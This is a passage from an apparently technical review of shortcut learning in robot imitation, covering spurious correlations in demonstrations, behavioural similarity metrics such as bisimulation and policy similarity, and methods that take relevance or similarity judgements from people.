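Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They paired one range of camera angles with one set of object positions and a second range with a second set, then tested three kinds of policy with the pairings swapped. When the angles within each dataset varied little and the two ranges were far apart, the policies relied entirely on the shortcut and never succeeded. Widening the ranges or bringing them closer together first reduced reliance on the shortcut and then raised the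 success rate. Adding object positions also helped, except with a policy that received no written instructions.

More variety hurt performance when it created new correlations. When the number of camera angles increased from two to ten but each task had its own angle, one model's success fell to zero on swapped pairings of task and angle.

In a test with a real robot arm, the researchers fine-tuned π0, a predecessor of π0.5, on 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, filmed by the left camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, filmed by the right. Both bags were always on the table. They then told the model to move each bag while using the other camera. People scored each attempt from video, giving 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an unclear case and 0 for no shortcut.

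| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each bag from one camera | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object added, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With artificial views from the other camera added | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object helped even though the demonstrations of moving each bag still came from only one camera. Rescorla and Wagner's rule predicts this if the cues are the requested object and the camera, because the rule adds the strengths of the cues. The third object requires the same action whichever camera is used, so the two cameras must end up with equal strengths for every action, and swapping them changes nothing. The robot's success rate was below 100%, perhaps because a network can also learn about a particular combination of request and camera, which the rule does not allow for.

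The experiment was small, with ten attempts in each condition. Xing and colleagues also report no comparison with a robot given the same number of extra demonstrations of the original two bags. But the artificial views helped without any new demonstrations, which suggests that breaking the correlation mattered more than the amount of data.

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, generated videos of demonstrations with new backgrounds and lighting. Training on too many of these videos could weaken what the policy learned from the real recordings, so the researchers used the features of the combined data to choose the proportion of generated videos. The chosen mixture improved success in unfamiliar conditions by more than 54%.

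### A book on a white background

In the tissue-bag experiment, the researchers knew which correlation they had created. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tried to find the demonstrations responsible for a failure without knowing this. One of their tasks was to take a book from a shelf. The demonstrator pulled it out horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. Both movements were equally common in training, but each occurred more often with a particular background colour, usually white for horizontal pulls.

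On a white background, the policy succeeded in 44% of 25 attempts. It often pulled horizontally even when a book was on top, and the book then fell.

Agia and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. The influence of a demonstrated action a in situation s on an action a′ that the robot took in situation s′ is

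−∇log π(a′|s′) · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(s, a),

where π is the policy's probability, ℓ is the training loss, and H records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Like the neural tangent kernel, this formula compares the gradients at two inputs, but it also adjusts for that curvature. The researchers added up each demonstration's influence on the actions in 25 trial runs, counting successful runs as +1 and failed runs as −1. A demonstration that made failed pulls more likely therefore received a low score.

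Horizontal pulls on a white background scored lowest. Removing such demonstrations made the set more balanced, and a policy trained on it succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts (84%), up from 11.

Another method trained classifiers to tell situations in failed runs from situations in successful ones. This method identified the book on top as the cause of failure, because failures happened when a book was there. Like the policy, it relied on a correlated feature as if it were a cause. A method that favoured consistent demonstrations kept too many horizontal pulls, because they varied less than vertical ones, and barely improved the success rate.

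The policy's continued reliance on the white background looks more like the availability bias in nonlinear networks than like overshadowing. The background does resemble an overshadowing cue, because it fills much of the image while the book on top is a smaller detail. But the book was the demonstrator's reason for the action, and the background was only loosely related to it, so after enough training Rescorla and Wagner's rule would give all the associative strength to the book.

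### Demonstrators who see less

Covering the dashboard helps by hiding a feature from the imitator. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) instead hid information from the demonstrator. In a maze game, some demonstrators saw the whole maze, while others saw only the area around their character. Both sets of recordings contained the full view, so the imitators had the same kind of input.

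Players with the restricted view explored more and took an average of 52 steps to reach the goal, compared with 29 for ordinary players. Policies trained on either group did well on the training mazes, but the policy that copied the restricted players did better on new ones. The extra steps alone did not explain the difference. A policy trained on 4,600 ordinary demonstrations, enough to match the number of steps in 2,000 restricted ones, still did poorly on new mazes.

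In another experiment, people guided a real robot arm to put pegs into holes of matching shapes. For some demonstrations, software covered the hole in the person's view. After training on square and star-shaped pegs, the robot that copied people who could see the hole inserted a plus-shaped peg in 20% of attempts and an elliptical one in 17%. The robot that copied people who couldn't see the hole succeeded in 100% and 96%.

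The proposed reason is that a person who can see the hole makes movements that suit that particular shape, while a person who cannot see it has to search in a way that works for many shapes. The paper proves an upper bound on the imitator's shortfall from the best possible performance. One term in this bound grows with

√(I/m),

where I is how much information about the particular task the demonstrator uses and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Reducing I to a quarter lowers this term as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks.

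However, the bound also accounts for any mistakes that the blindfold causes. In a version that added random noise to the demonstrators' view instead of covering the hole, moderate noise raised the robot's success rate to 96% and 79% on the two new shapes. With severe noise, the demonstrators succeeded only 58% of the time, and the robot's success rate fell to 21% and 54%.

The benefit may also have come from practice at recovering from errors, which would help with any small misalignment, whether or not the robot had relied too much on the shape of the hole. Blindfolded demonstrations covered a wider variety of situations, and the robot that copied them did better even on the square and the star.

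The blindfold makes the hole's shape a poor predictor of the demonstrator's movements, so the imitator has less reason to use it. In blocking and overshadowing, by contrast, an animal learns little about a cue that does predict the outcome. The shape is also not a shortcut in the usual sense, since sighted demonstrators do choose their movements because of it, but two shapes are too few for the imitator to learn how the right movement depends on shape.

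The policies also needed a memory, because a good search depends on what the robot has already tried. Information about past actions had, however, misled the policies in de Haan and colleagues' experiments.

### Why more of the same data helps so little

If every horizontal pull had a white background and every vertical pull a dark one, an imitator could not tell whether the direction of the pull depended on the background or on the book on top, just as it could not tell whether colour or size mattered with the first two cups. No number of further demonstrations of the same kind would help.

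When the correlation is imperfect, more data adds exceptions but doesn't change their proportion. In the braking example, 200 frames contain two exceptions and 200,000 frames contain 2,000, so exceptions are 1% of the frames in the average loss either way. This may be why, given many more demonstrations, some of de Haan and colleagues' policies eventually caught up and others did not.

A pigeon that relies on the wrong cue can discover its mistake when it pecks and gets no food, but a cloned policy gets no such correction, because training only compares its actions with the recorded ones. It needs demonstrations that separate the features, such as a white background with a book on top. The engineer can record these deliberately, have an expert label the situations that the policy reaches on its own, as in DAgger, or ask people to mark the relevant features.

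### Finding out which feature is in control

Held-back demonstrations cannot reveal a shortcut if they contain the same correlation as the training data. In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) argue that many standard tests have this flaw because they train and test agents under the same conditions. They propose a maze test in which researchers can change the walls, start and goal separately.

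A simple way to check whether an imitator relies on a feature is to remove it. *LangForce* (2026) trained a robot model without written instructions and found that it succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them. The small gap shows that these tasks barely require instructions, but the model trained with instructions may still use them. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tests this more directly by removing the instructions from models already trained with them. The models still did well on the LIBERO benchmark, where the scene usually reveals the task.

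De Haan and colleagues developed a remedy based on removing inputs. They trained one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it could act on any subset. They then ran it with different subsets and used the rewards to work out which inputs to keep. In the two control tasks, this method found the true causes within tens of runs. It needs rewards, and it works less well when each number in the input mixes several features, so for the Atari games the researchers first had to train another network to separate the features.

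A more informative test changes one feature so that rival explanations predict different actions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on six vision-language-action models in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They either moved the requested object or asked for a different object in the same scene, and recorded where the robot's gripper first closed. Unlike a success rate, that location can reveal why the robot failed.

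| Test | Follows the familiar scene | Follows a place linked to the instruction | Locates the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene and request | Object | Object | Object |
| Object moved | Its old place | Its old place | Its new place |
| Different object requested | Original target's place | Requested object's place in training | Requested object's current place |

When the object was moved, five models almost always reached for its old location. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. When asked for a different object, the models showed two kinds of shortcut. Three still went to the original target's location, while π0 and a related model went to where the requested object had been in training, as π0.5 usually did.

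π0.5's arm usually went to a moved object's old position, although the model's attention could have suggested otherwise. Attention controls how much each part of the network draws on other parts, and it linked the object's name to the new position 6.4 times as strongly as to an average part of the image. To find out what controlled the arm, Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes from the instruction to the action, one through the image and one direct. Under a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to zero, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The model was therefore using the object's position, but the direct route usually overrode it.

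In the familiar scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts when the direct route was blocked, so an engineer who tested only those scenes would have concluded that the route hardly mattered. Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the image route's effect and removed the direct route's while the model was choosing its movements. On a larger set of tests, this raised the rate of reaching moved objects from 22.0% to 52.6% without further training.

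## Treating situations as alike when they call for the same actions

The policies that relied on camera angles and backgrounds treated scenes as similar because they looked similar. One proposed remedy is a behavioural metric, which treats two situations as similar when they call for the same actions or lead to the same outcomes, however different they look. If an owner sorts cups by colour, the small blue cup is close to the large blue one under this metric because both go on the right shelf. Acquired equivalence in animals is comparable because it depends on shared consequences.

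### Alike in reward and in what follows

Behavioural metrics come from reinforcement learning, which describes a task as a set of states, the actions available in each, the reward for each action, and the probability of each possible next state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. This is all or nothing, so Ferns, Panangaden and Precup turned it into a distance in 2004. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, give it as

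d(x,y) = max over actions a of [ |R(x,a) − R(y,a)| + γ · W(P(x,a), P(y,a)) ].

R is the reward and P gives the probabilities of the next states. W is the Wasserstein distance. Turning one set of probabilities into the other means moving probability between states, and W is the smallest possible total of each amount moved times the distance between the two states. If each action leads to one definite state, W is the distance between the two next states. The formula defines distance in terms of itself, so a computer can start with every distance at zero and apply the formula repeatedly until the distances converge.

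Lax bisimulation is a looser version of bisimulation that lets different actions correspond, so a room can match its mirror image with left and right exchanged. Another looser version, π-bisimulation, compares only what happens when the agent follows one policy π, which makes it much easier to estimate.

π-bisimulation can merge states that need different actions. Suppose a robot earns one point for putting a cup on the correct shelf, and the task then ends. If π is the correct policy, a red cup and a blue cup each lead to one point and nothing more, so the distance between them is zero, although they belong on different shelves. The full version avoids this mistake because it also compares what "left" would earn for each cup, which is one point for the red cup and none for the blue.

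The full version can still match the wrong states when rewards differ in size. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two short tasks. Suppose a robot in each of two houses must pick up a cup and then put it down. A correct step earns 1 point in the first house and 3 in the second, while a wrong step earns nothing and ends the task. With γ at 0.9, the two "pick up" states are 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 apart, but "pick up" in the first house is only 3 away from "put down" in the second. A robot in the first house that copied the action from the nearest state in the second would therefore try to put the cup down before picking it up.

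An imitator has a more basic difficulty with bisimulation, since demonstrations don't usually include rewards.

### Comparing actions instead of rewards

Agarwal and colleagues kept the form of bisimulation but replaced the difference in rewards with a difference in actions. Their policy similarity metric is

d*(x,y) = DIST(π*(x), π*(y)) + γ · W₁(d*)(P*(x), P*(y)).

Here π* is the optimal policy, and P*(x) gives the probabilities of the next states when the agent follows it from x. The first term measures how much the right actions differ now. For a fixed set of actions it is the total variation distance, which is 0 if both states call for the same action and 1 if they call for different ones. The second term measures how much the right behaviour will differ later. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance again, with d* as the cost of moving probability. When every action has one definite result, the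 formula reduces to

d*(x,y) = DIST(π*(x), π*(y)) + γ · d*(x′,y′),

where x′ and y′ are the next states.

Suppose an agent has to walk up to an obstacle and jump over it. In task X it starts two steps from the jumping point, so the correct actions are to move right twice, jump and then stop. In task Y it starts one step away, so the correct actions are to move right once, jump and then stop. The agent never leaves the last state.

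The calculation works backwards from the end. The two "stop" states are at distance 0. The two "jump" states are also at distance 0, because they call for the same action and lead to the two "stop" states. Likewise, the last "right" in X and the only "right" in Y are at distance 0. The two starting states also both call for "right", but one step later X calls for "right" and Y for "jump", and a step after that X calls for "jump" and Y for "stop". With γ at 0.9, the distance between the starting states is therefore 0 + 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.71. The other distances are calculated the same way.

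| | Y: right | Y: jump | Y: stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: first right | 1.71 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| X: second right | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| X: jump | 1.9 | 0 | 1 |
| X: stop | 1.9 | 1 | 0 |

The metric pairs states that are equally far from the obstacle and ignores how far the agent has already walked. It also correctly assigns a distance of 0 to the "pick up" states in the two houses, whatever the rewards.

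### What the metric guarantees

Suppose an agent knows the right actions in an old environment and has to act in a new one. In each new state y, it finds the old state x̃ with the smallest d* and takes the action that was right there. Agarwal and colleagues proved that

expected sum of γᵗ · TV(t) ≤ (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) · d*(x̃,y),

where TV(t) is the total variation distance between the copied action and the right one at step t. If d* is zero, the copied behaviour is optimal. No such bound is possible for π-bisimulation, as the red and blue cups show, because they were at distance zero and still needed different actions.

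With γ at 0.9, the multiplier is 1.9/0.1 = 19. TV is at most 1, so the sum on the left is at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. The bound is therefore informative only if 19 · d* is below 10, or d* is below about 0.526. This is a strict condition when actions either match or don't. A single difference k steps ahead adds 0.9ᵏ to the distance, which is 0.531 for k = 6 and 0.478 for k = 7. The old and new states must therefore call for the same actions for at least the first seven steps (k = 0 to 6) for the bound to be informative.

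The theorem also counts wrong actions without regard to their consequences. One mistimed jump adds at most 1 to a sum that could reach 10, but it can make the agent fail the task.

Le Lan and colleagues compared state metrics by a different standard, continuity, meaning whether a quantity changes only slightly between states that the metric places close together. If a metric keeps every state apart, any function is continuous but nothing learned in one state carries over to another, while if it puts all states together, everything carries over but only constant functions are continuous. Behavioural metrics lie between these extremes. However, they found most commonly discussed metrics poorly suited to algorithms that convert representations into values, which are estimates of future reward, and proposed new metrics based on the values themselves.

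If an imitating agent's states form a connected space and its actions are separate options, a deterministic policy can be continuous only if it takes the same action everywhere. Suppose a robot sorts cups onto two shelves by colour, and a row of cups shifts gradually from red to blue. The robot has to switch shelves somewhere in the row, and the two cups on either side of that point look almost identical. The policy similarity metric places cups that belong on different shelves at least 1 apart, so the row is no longer connected under that metric. The camera image still changes gradually, though, so a network that embeds the cups according to this metric has to learn an abrupt change at exactly the right place.

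### The jumping task

Agarwal and colleagues tested their metric on a larger version of the jumping problem, in which the agent sees only an image. The obstacle can be in 26 positions and the floor can be at 11 heights, which makes 286 tasks. The agent trained on 18 of them and was then tested on the other 268 without further training. Each training task contained many examples of "right" but just one of "jump", so the agent saw only 18 jumps.

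The agent learned by imitating optimal runs. At the same time, contrastive learning trained its network to give similar embeddings to states that the metric paired across tasks and dissimilar embeddings to the rest. Some agents also trained with data augmentation, which applied random filters to the images to vary their colours and textures. In the "wide" grid, the training tasks were spread out, so many test tasks lay between them. In the "narrow" grid, they were close together, so the agent had to extrapolate. In a third pattern, they were placed at random. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over 100 runs.

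| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularization | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Policy similarity | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Augmentation | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Augmentation and bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| Augmentation and policy similarity | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

Adding bisimulation made the augmented agent worse on every grid. Bisimulation paired states that were equally far from the start, even though the agent has to jump at different times when the obstacles are in different places. Policy similarity paired states by their distance from the obstacle, which determines when the agent should jump.

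The training method mattered as much as the choice of metric. When the researchers trained the embedding distances to match the policy similarity distances exactly, instead of using contrastive learning, success on the wide grid fell from 87.0% to 17.5%, far below augmentation alone. With bisimulation, exact matching did better, at 41.4% compared with 23.1% for contrastive learning. This is probably because contrastive learning imposes a metric's pairings more firmly, which improves results when the pairings are right but worsens them when they are wrong.

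Policy similarity showed an advantage over augmentation in a variation where the agent had to jump over red obstacles but run into green ones. Augmentation with random filters taught the agent to ignore colour, so it confused the two kinds and succeeded less often on red obstacles than without augmentation. Policy similarity did better because it teaches the agent to ignore a feature only when the right actions don't depend on it. With augmentation, an engineer has to know beforehand which features are safe to alter.

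### The missing action

A robot could use policy similarity to place the small blue cup only if it already knew which shelf the cup belongs on, and then it would not need the metric. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that copying from the nearest state is impractical because finding that state requires the optimal policy in the new environment.

In their experiments, they therefore calculated the metric only between training tasks, where they knew the right actions, and relied on the network to give new images suitable embeddings. Those embeddings depend on a different similarity, which comes from the network's design, its earlier training and any augmentation. The results on the narrow grid fit this account. Without augmentation, policy similarity solved 9.3% of the test tasks, no better than standard regularization, even though its distances between the training tasks were correct. With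 augmentation, it solved 52.4%, mostly tasks close to those in training.

A network can still learn from known situations what to ignore, which partly answers the objection. If the demonstrations show large and small red cups going left, the metric places them close together, and the network may learn to disregard size in general. It would then place the small blue cup near the large blue one. In one experiment, Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple linear policy in two environments. They gave it extra inputs that differed between the environments and predicted the right actions in training but not afterwards. Merging states with near-zero policy similarity distance made the policy almost optimal in new environments, while the other methods relied on the misleading inputs and did badly.

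This works only if the irrelevant feature varies across the demonstrations. With just the two original cups, an agent can satisfy the metric equally well by learning to separate them by size or by colour.

Another option is to estimate the missing actions with a policy the agent has already learned. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the resulting error in the metric is limited by how far that policy departs from the optimal one, both in the two states being compared and in the states that follow them. They tested this approach on six simulated robot tasks with videos playing in the background, using two videos for training and 30 others for testing. Agents that used policy similarity scored between 2% and 29% higher, depending on the task, than agents that started from the same learned policies but did not use it. In the jumping task, the method worked almost as well when the policy used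 to calculate the metric chose the wrong action up to 40% of the time.

Those wrong actions were random, however, and the agent still imitated the correct ones. An imitator's mistakes about a new situation are systematic. If a robot already groups cups by size, it will guess that the small blue cup goes on the left shelf, and a metric calculated from that guess will rate it as similar to the other cups there.

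Even for known situations, demonstrations show what the person did but not why. Suppose an owner puts red cups on the left for a guest with an allergy, and cracked cups on the left because they need repair. If the robot handles both in the same way, the distance between them under policy similarity is zero. When the guest leaves and the owner starts putting red cups on the right, a network with this metric would tend to move the cracked cups too. Grouping by action also would not have fixed the driving policy that relied on the brake light, since a network could group nearly all the frames correctly from the brake light alone.

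### Later tests in reinforcement learning

Researchers have continued to revise bisimulation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, object to the fixed weights it gives to differences in reward and in the states that follow, and let those weights adapt during training. *PAMD* (2026) points out that most methods choose the embedding's distance formula in advance and assume behavioural distances will fit it. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, extend bisimulation to pairs of different environments and prove tighter bounds on policy transfer than the standard version allows.

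The largest test of such metrics gives reason for caution. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, compared five methods based on learned behavioural metrics with two that used none, on 34 simulated control tasks with various kinds of irrelevant noise. Besides the rewards, they measured how well each network filtered out the noise, using the score

(N − P) / (N + P).

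P is the average distance between the embeddings of two observations that differ only in noise, and N is the average distance for two randomly chosen observations. A network scores 1 if noise has no effect on its embeddings, and 0 if changing only the noise moves them as far, on average, as choosing another observation at random.

The metrics contributed less than earlier work had suggested. SimSR, the best method on tasks without images, owed much of its success instead to training the network to predict its own next embedding and to normalizing the embeddings. DeepMDP, which predicts rewards and next embeddings but has no behavioural metric, did about as well with normalization. On one difficult task, adding normalization raised DeepMDP's average score from 168 to 926, compared with 885 for SimSR. When Luo and colleagues trained a separate network on the metric alone, the benefit for filtering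 noise was marginal.

Exact bisimulation would ignore the noise, so at least part of the problem comes from the approximations. All the methods tested compare states under the agent's current policy, which can react to noise, and they estimate rewards and next states from limited experience. An imitator avoids some of these problems because it can compare recorded actions directly.

### Action similarity in robot imitation

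*CLASS* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to policy similarity in behaviour cloning. It compares the 16 actions that follow each recorded image instead of using the recursive formula. Liang, Chen and Liu (2023) had also used whole action sequences in *Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that comparing single steps gives too little information about a situation. CLASS allows for differences in speed, so a slow reach can match a fast one. It trains an encoder to give similar embeddings to the images in roughly the closest 1–2.5% of pairs, with the most weight on the most similar pairs.

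Lee and colleagues tested an encoder trained with CLASS in a nearest-neighbour imitator and compared it with VINN's encoder, which learns without the actions. Over five simulated tasks with a fixed camera and fixed colours, success averaged 92% with CLASS and 24% with VINN's training. When the camera moved or the colours varied between demonstrations, the averages fell to 74% and 14%. CLASS also helped when its encoder was the starting point for an ordinary trained policy. In three real-robot tasks where the researchers moved the camera after each demonstration, a policy that started from the CLASS encoder completed 60% of attempts, compared with 5% for one that started from an ImageNet encoder.

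These large gains come from situations where the right actions are known. The demonstrations covered a region of camera positions, so CLASS could learn to treat different views of the same moment as alike. When the camera was outside that region, performance fell sharply. The real robot also sometimes failed to grasp a mug and then continued to the rack with an empty gripper. Action similarity may do little to prevent this, because no demonstrator carries an empty gripper to the rack, so the recorded actions don't distinguish holding a mug from missing it.

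Tao and Huang (2026), in *Reading Geometric Anchors*, tested CLASS on new viewpoints after training it with artificial images of each scene from other angles. Across two sets of simulated tasks, it succeeded 76.3% of the time, only slightly more than an ordinary policy trained with the same kind of images (74.5%). It did better on one set (74.9% against 62.5%) and worse on the other (77.6% against 86.5%). Their own method, which estimates where surfaces are in space and combines that information at fixed points around the robot, reached 91.1%. Tao and Huang's explanation is that giving two views the same action label doesn't identify which physical parts of the scene the action depends on. A geometric method has some of that information built in.

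Other researchers have used different signals to group situations. In *Learning Representations in Video Game Agents with Supervised Contrastive Imitation Learning*, Celemin, Brennan and colleagues (2025) grouped game images by the player's action and found that this generalized better than predicting actions alone. *Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses the robot's physical state, on the grounds that it gives a more stable signal.

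### Checking an inherited metric against actions

Behavioural similarity can also serve as a test of a metric that a network already has. Engineers often fine-tune a robot model while pushing its internal features towards those of another pretrained network, called the teacher, in the hope of adding knowledge about objects or space. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure*, asked which teachers help. For each demonstrated state, they found the ten nearest states from the same task in the teacher's features and compared the expert's next 50 actions. The score is

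1 − (average difference in actions from the ten neighbours / average difference from random states).

A score of 0.5 means that the expert's actions after neighbouring states differ half as much as those after random ones.

They used 14 teachers to fine-tune π0.5 on 16 simulated tasks, then tested it with distracting objects and with new textures and lighting. A teacher's score had a correlation of 0.87 with success in these altered scenes, compared with 0.17 for its accuracy at recognizing objects and −0.52 for a measure of its spatial structure. All 11 ordinary vision networks scored lower than π0.5 itself, and using them as teachers reduced its success in altered scenes by 10 to 39 percentage points. OpenVLA-OFT, a weaker robot model that scored 0.31, improved from 17.5% to 25.8% with a teacher that scored 0.51.

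The correlation of 0.87 probably overstates how well the score separates ordinary teachers, because the highest and lowest success rates both came from the other three teachers. These were a network with random weights and two robot policies, one of them trained on demonstrations from altered scenes. In the unaltered scenes, where success varied much less, the correlation was 0.49 and not statistically significant.

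This score has the same circularity. The researchers calculated it separately for each kind of scene, so the correlation of 0.87 depended on knowing the expert's actions in the altered scenes. A simulator can supply those actions, but an engineer with a real robot usually has only the original demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues tested this situation by using recordings from the unaltered setting to choose a teacher for a small robot model. The model succeeded in 22 of 60 attempts, compared with 18 without a teacher and 12 with a teacher that had scored lower than the model itself.

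## Taking the similarity metric from people

Engineers often don't know the right actions for new situations, but they can sometimes ask the demonstrator which situations are alike. An owner who sorts cups by colour could say that the small blue cup belongs with the large blue one, even if the robot's network groups cups by size. Several research groups propose taking the metric from people, so that an imitator treats two situations as alike when its demonstrator would.

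### What copying takes for granted

Bobu and colleagues argue for this on the grounds that copying works only if the robot's representation of a situation contains the person's. People reduce what they observe to what matters for the task and act on that, while the robot has different sensors and picks out its own features. If the robot's camera records red and blue as the same shade of grey, no number of demonstrations will teach the robot to sort by colour.

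A robot that does record colour also records many other features, and the demonstrations may not show which ones matter. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, explain this with a linear policy, and their argument applies to the cups. If blue and large are coded as +1 and red and small as −1, a policy with weight 1 − v on colour and v on size fits the two original demonstrations for any v. For the small blue cup, however, the output is (1 − v) − v = 1 − 2v. If v is above one half, the output is negative and the robot puts the cup on the left shelf, although the owner would put it on the right.

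Bobu and colleagues conclude that matching the two representations more closely always takes human effort. People can give more varied demonstrations, list the relevant features by hand, or do some simpler task whose answers reveal what they attend to.

### Asking which two are most alike

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried a simpler task of this kind in *SIRL*, in which a person watches three robot movements and picks the two most alike. Suppose that in two of them the robot carries a mug low over the table and well away from a laptop, though by quite different routes, and in the third it carries the mug over the laptop. Someone who cares about the laptop will probably pair the first two.

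A network then learns to give each movement an embedding that agrees with these answers. If the person paired P₁ with P₂ and left out N, the loss is

max(d(P₁,P₂) − d(P₁,N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₁,P₂) − d(P₂,N) + α, 0),

where d is the squared distance between two embeddings and α is a margin. With α at 1, suppose that d is 4 between the paired movements, 3 between P₁ and N, and 6 between P₂ and N. The first term is 4 − 3 + 1 = 2, and the second is zero because P₂ is already far enough from N. Training therefore moves P₁ towards P₂ and away from N.

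In the second stage, the person sees two movements, A and B, and says which they prefer. Another network computes a reward R from the embedding and predicts that the person will choose A with probability

exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73%. The same embedding can support opposite preferences, such as keeping a full mug away from the laptop and putting an empty one near it to save space.

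Separating similarity from preference also lets an owner say that a red cup and a cracked cup are different even though both go on the left shelf. A metric based on actions would miss that difference.

The first tests used simulated people, who compared movements on four features. In the harder setting, the features were a robot arm's height above a table, the tilt of the object it carried, and its distances from a laptop and from a person. The network received each movement as 2,037 numbers, without a list of the features. After 1,000 answers, SIRL's embedding predicted the four features and new preferences better than any alternative, including embeddings trained on the same number of preferences. With only 100 answers, it had no clear advantage in predicting preferences. An untrained network often did better than one trained on preferences, perhaps because the trained one had learned features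 that only happened to correlate with those preferences.

The benefit was much smaller with real people. Ten participants each answered 100 similarity questions about a simulated arm, and the researchers pooled the answers. The resulting embedding was about twice as good as an untrained network at predicting the two relevant features, height and distance from the laptop. It also improved predictions of preferences, even for a person whose similarity answers the researchers had left out. But the researchers had told participants which two features mattered. Some participants' judgements changed with the viewpoint, and some participants struggled when the two features implied different answers. The study tested only preference learning, so it provides only indirect evidence about robots that copy actions.

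### Pointing out what matters

CIVIL, the method Dai and colleagues tested in 2025, collects information about relevance during the demonstrations. The person first sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter, then names objects aloud while demonstrating, for example "pick up the cup". A vision model finds the named objects, and the software blacks out everything else in the images. The policy learns from these masked images, and part of its representation has to encode the markers' positions. A second network then learns to extract the same features from the full images, so the robot needs no markers or speech when it works alone.

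In one simulated task, the demonstrations showed a robot picking up a red block from the left or right of a table but never the centre. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked the block up from the centre, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. But CIVIL's second network also trained on extra images of randomly arranged scenes, labelled with the block's position. These presumably included blocks in the centre, so knowing what to look at doesn't explain the whole gap.

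A real robot arm then learned four kitchen tasks from 10 or 20 demonstrations each. In one task, it had to stir vegetables but scoop meat, and during training there was always a tomato can near the vegetables and a sauce bottle near the meat. On all four tasks, CIVIL did better than a method that used spoken instructions and one that used outlines of the relevant objects, which succeeded less than 15% of the time.

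In the most useful comparison, ten students had equal time to teach with and without markers and speech. In five minutes, they recorded about nine demonstrations with them or about 11 without. The researchers then trained policies on seven minutes of pooled data from each condition to put a cup under a coffee machine, with other objects scattered around. CIVIL succeeded in more than 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for behaviour cloning. Behaviour cloning failed to pick up the cup in 48% of tests and CIVIL in 15%, although the cup always started in the same place. Eight of the ten students had dealt with robots before, and the tests of each policy covered only nine arrangements of objects, repeated over three training runs.

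CIVIL depends on the person remembering to indicate everything relevant. It also works mainly with whole objects, so it would not settle the question about the small blue cup. If the owner says "look at the cup", the unmasked part of the image still shows both the cup's colour and its size.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that edits individual features instead. After the robot makes a mistake, the person corrects it in ordinary language, and a language model (GPT-4o) can add a missing feature, broaden one that is too narrow, or remove an irrelevant one. If the person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds the distance to the laptop as a feature, broadens it to cover all electronics, and drops a feature about a bowl. Demonstrations then determine how much each remaining feature matters.

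The tests scored behaviour from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A rival method that could only add features scored 1.00 when a feature was missing but 0.59 when an existing one was too narrow. FLEX did better overall than the rival methods, both in simulation and with real people's corrections. But the step from laptops to all electronics is the language model's guess about what the person meant, so part of the metric still comes from pretraining.

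### Human-like similarity and learning from few examples

If people's similarity judgements reflect what matters in the world, a network that shares them should need fewer examples to learn from. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, tested this on 491 vision networks, using over 425,000 human judgements of how alike two pictures were. The networks that agreed most with people were far better than average at learning new categories from few examples, but those that agreed least were also better than average.

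Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this U-shape from information theory. Suppose a teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it closer to x than to y?", and the learner's metric gives the opposite answer with probability ε. Each answer then carries

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. This is 1 when ε is zero, 0.53 when ε is 0.1, and 0.12 when ε is 0.3, so at 0.3 the learner needs about eight times as many answers as with perfect agreement. At 0.5 the answers are useless. At 0.9 each is worth 0.53 bits again, because a learner that is nearly always wrong can reverse every answer.

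The pattern also appeared when networks trained on photographs had to recognize the same objects shown as paintings, toys or statues. On one measure of agreement with people, the five highest-scoring networks were right 62% of the time, the five nearest the average 39%, and the five lowest-scoring 51%.

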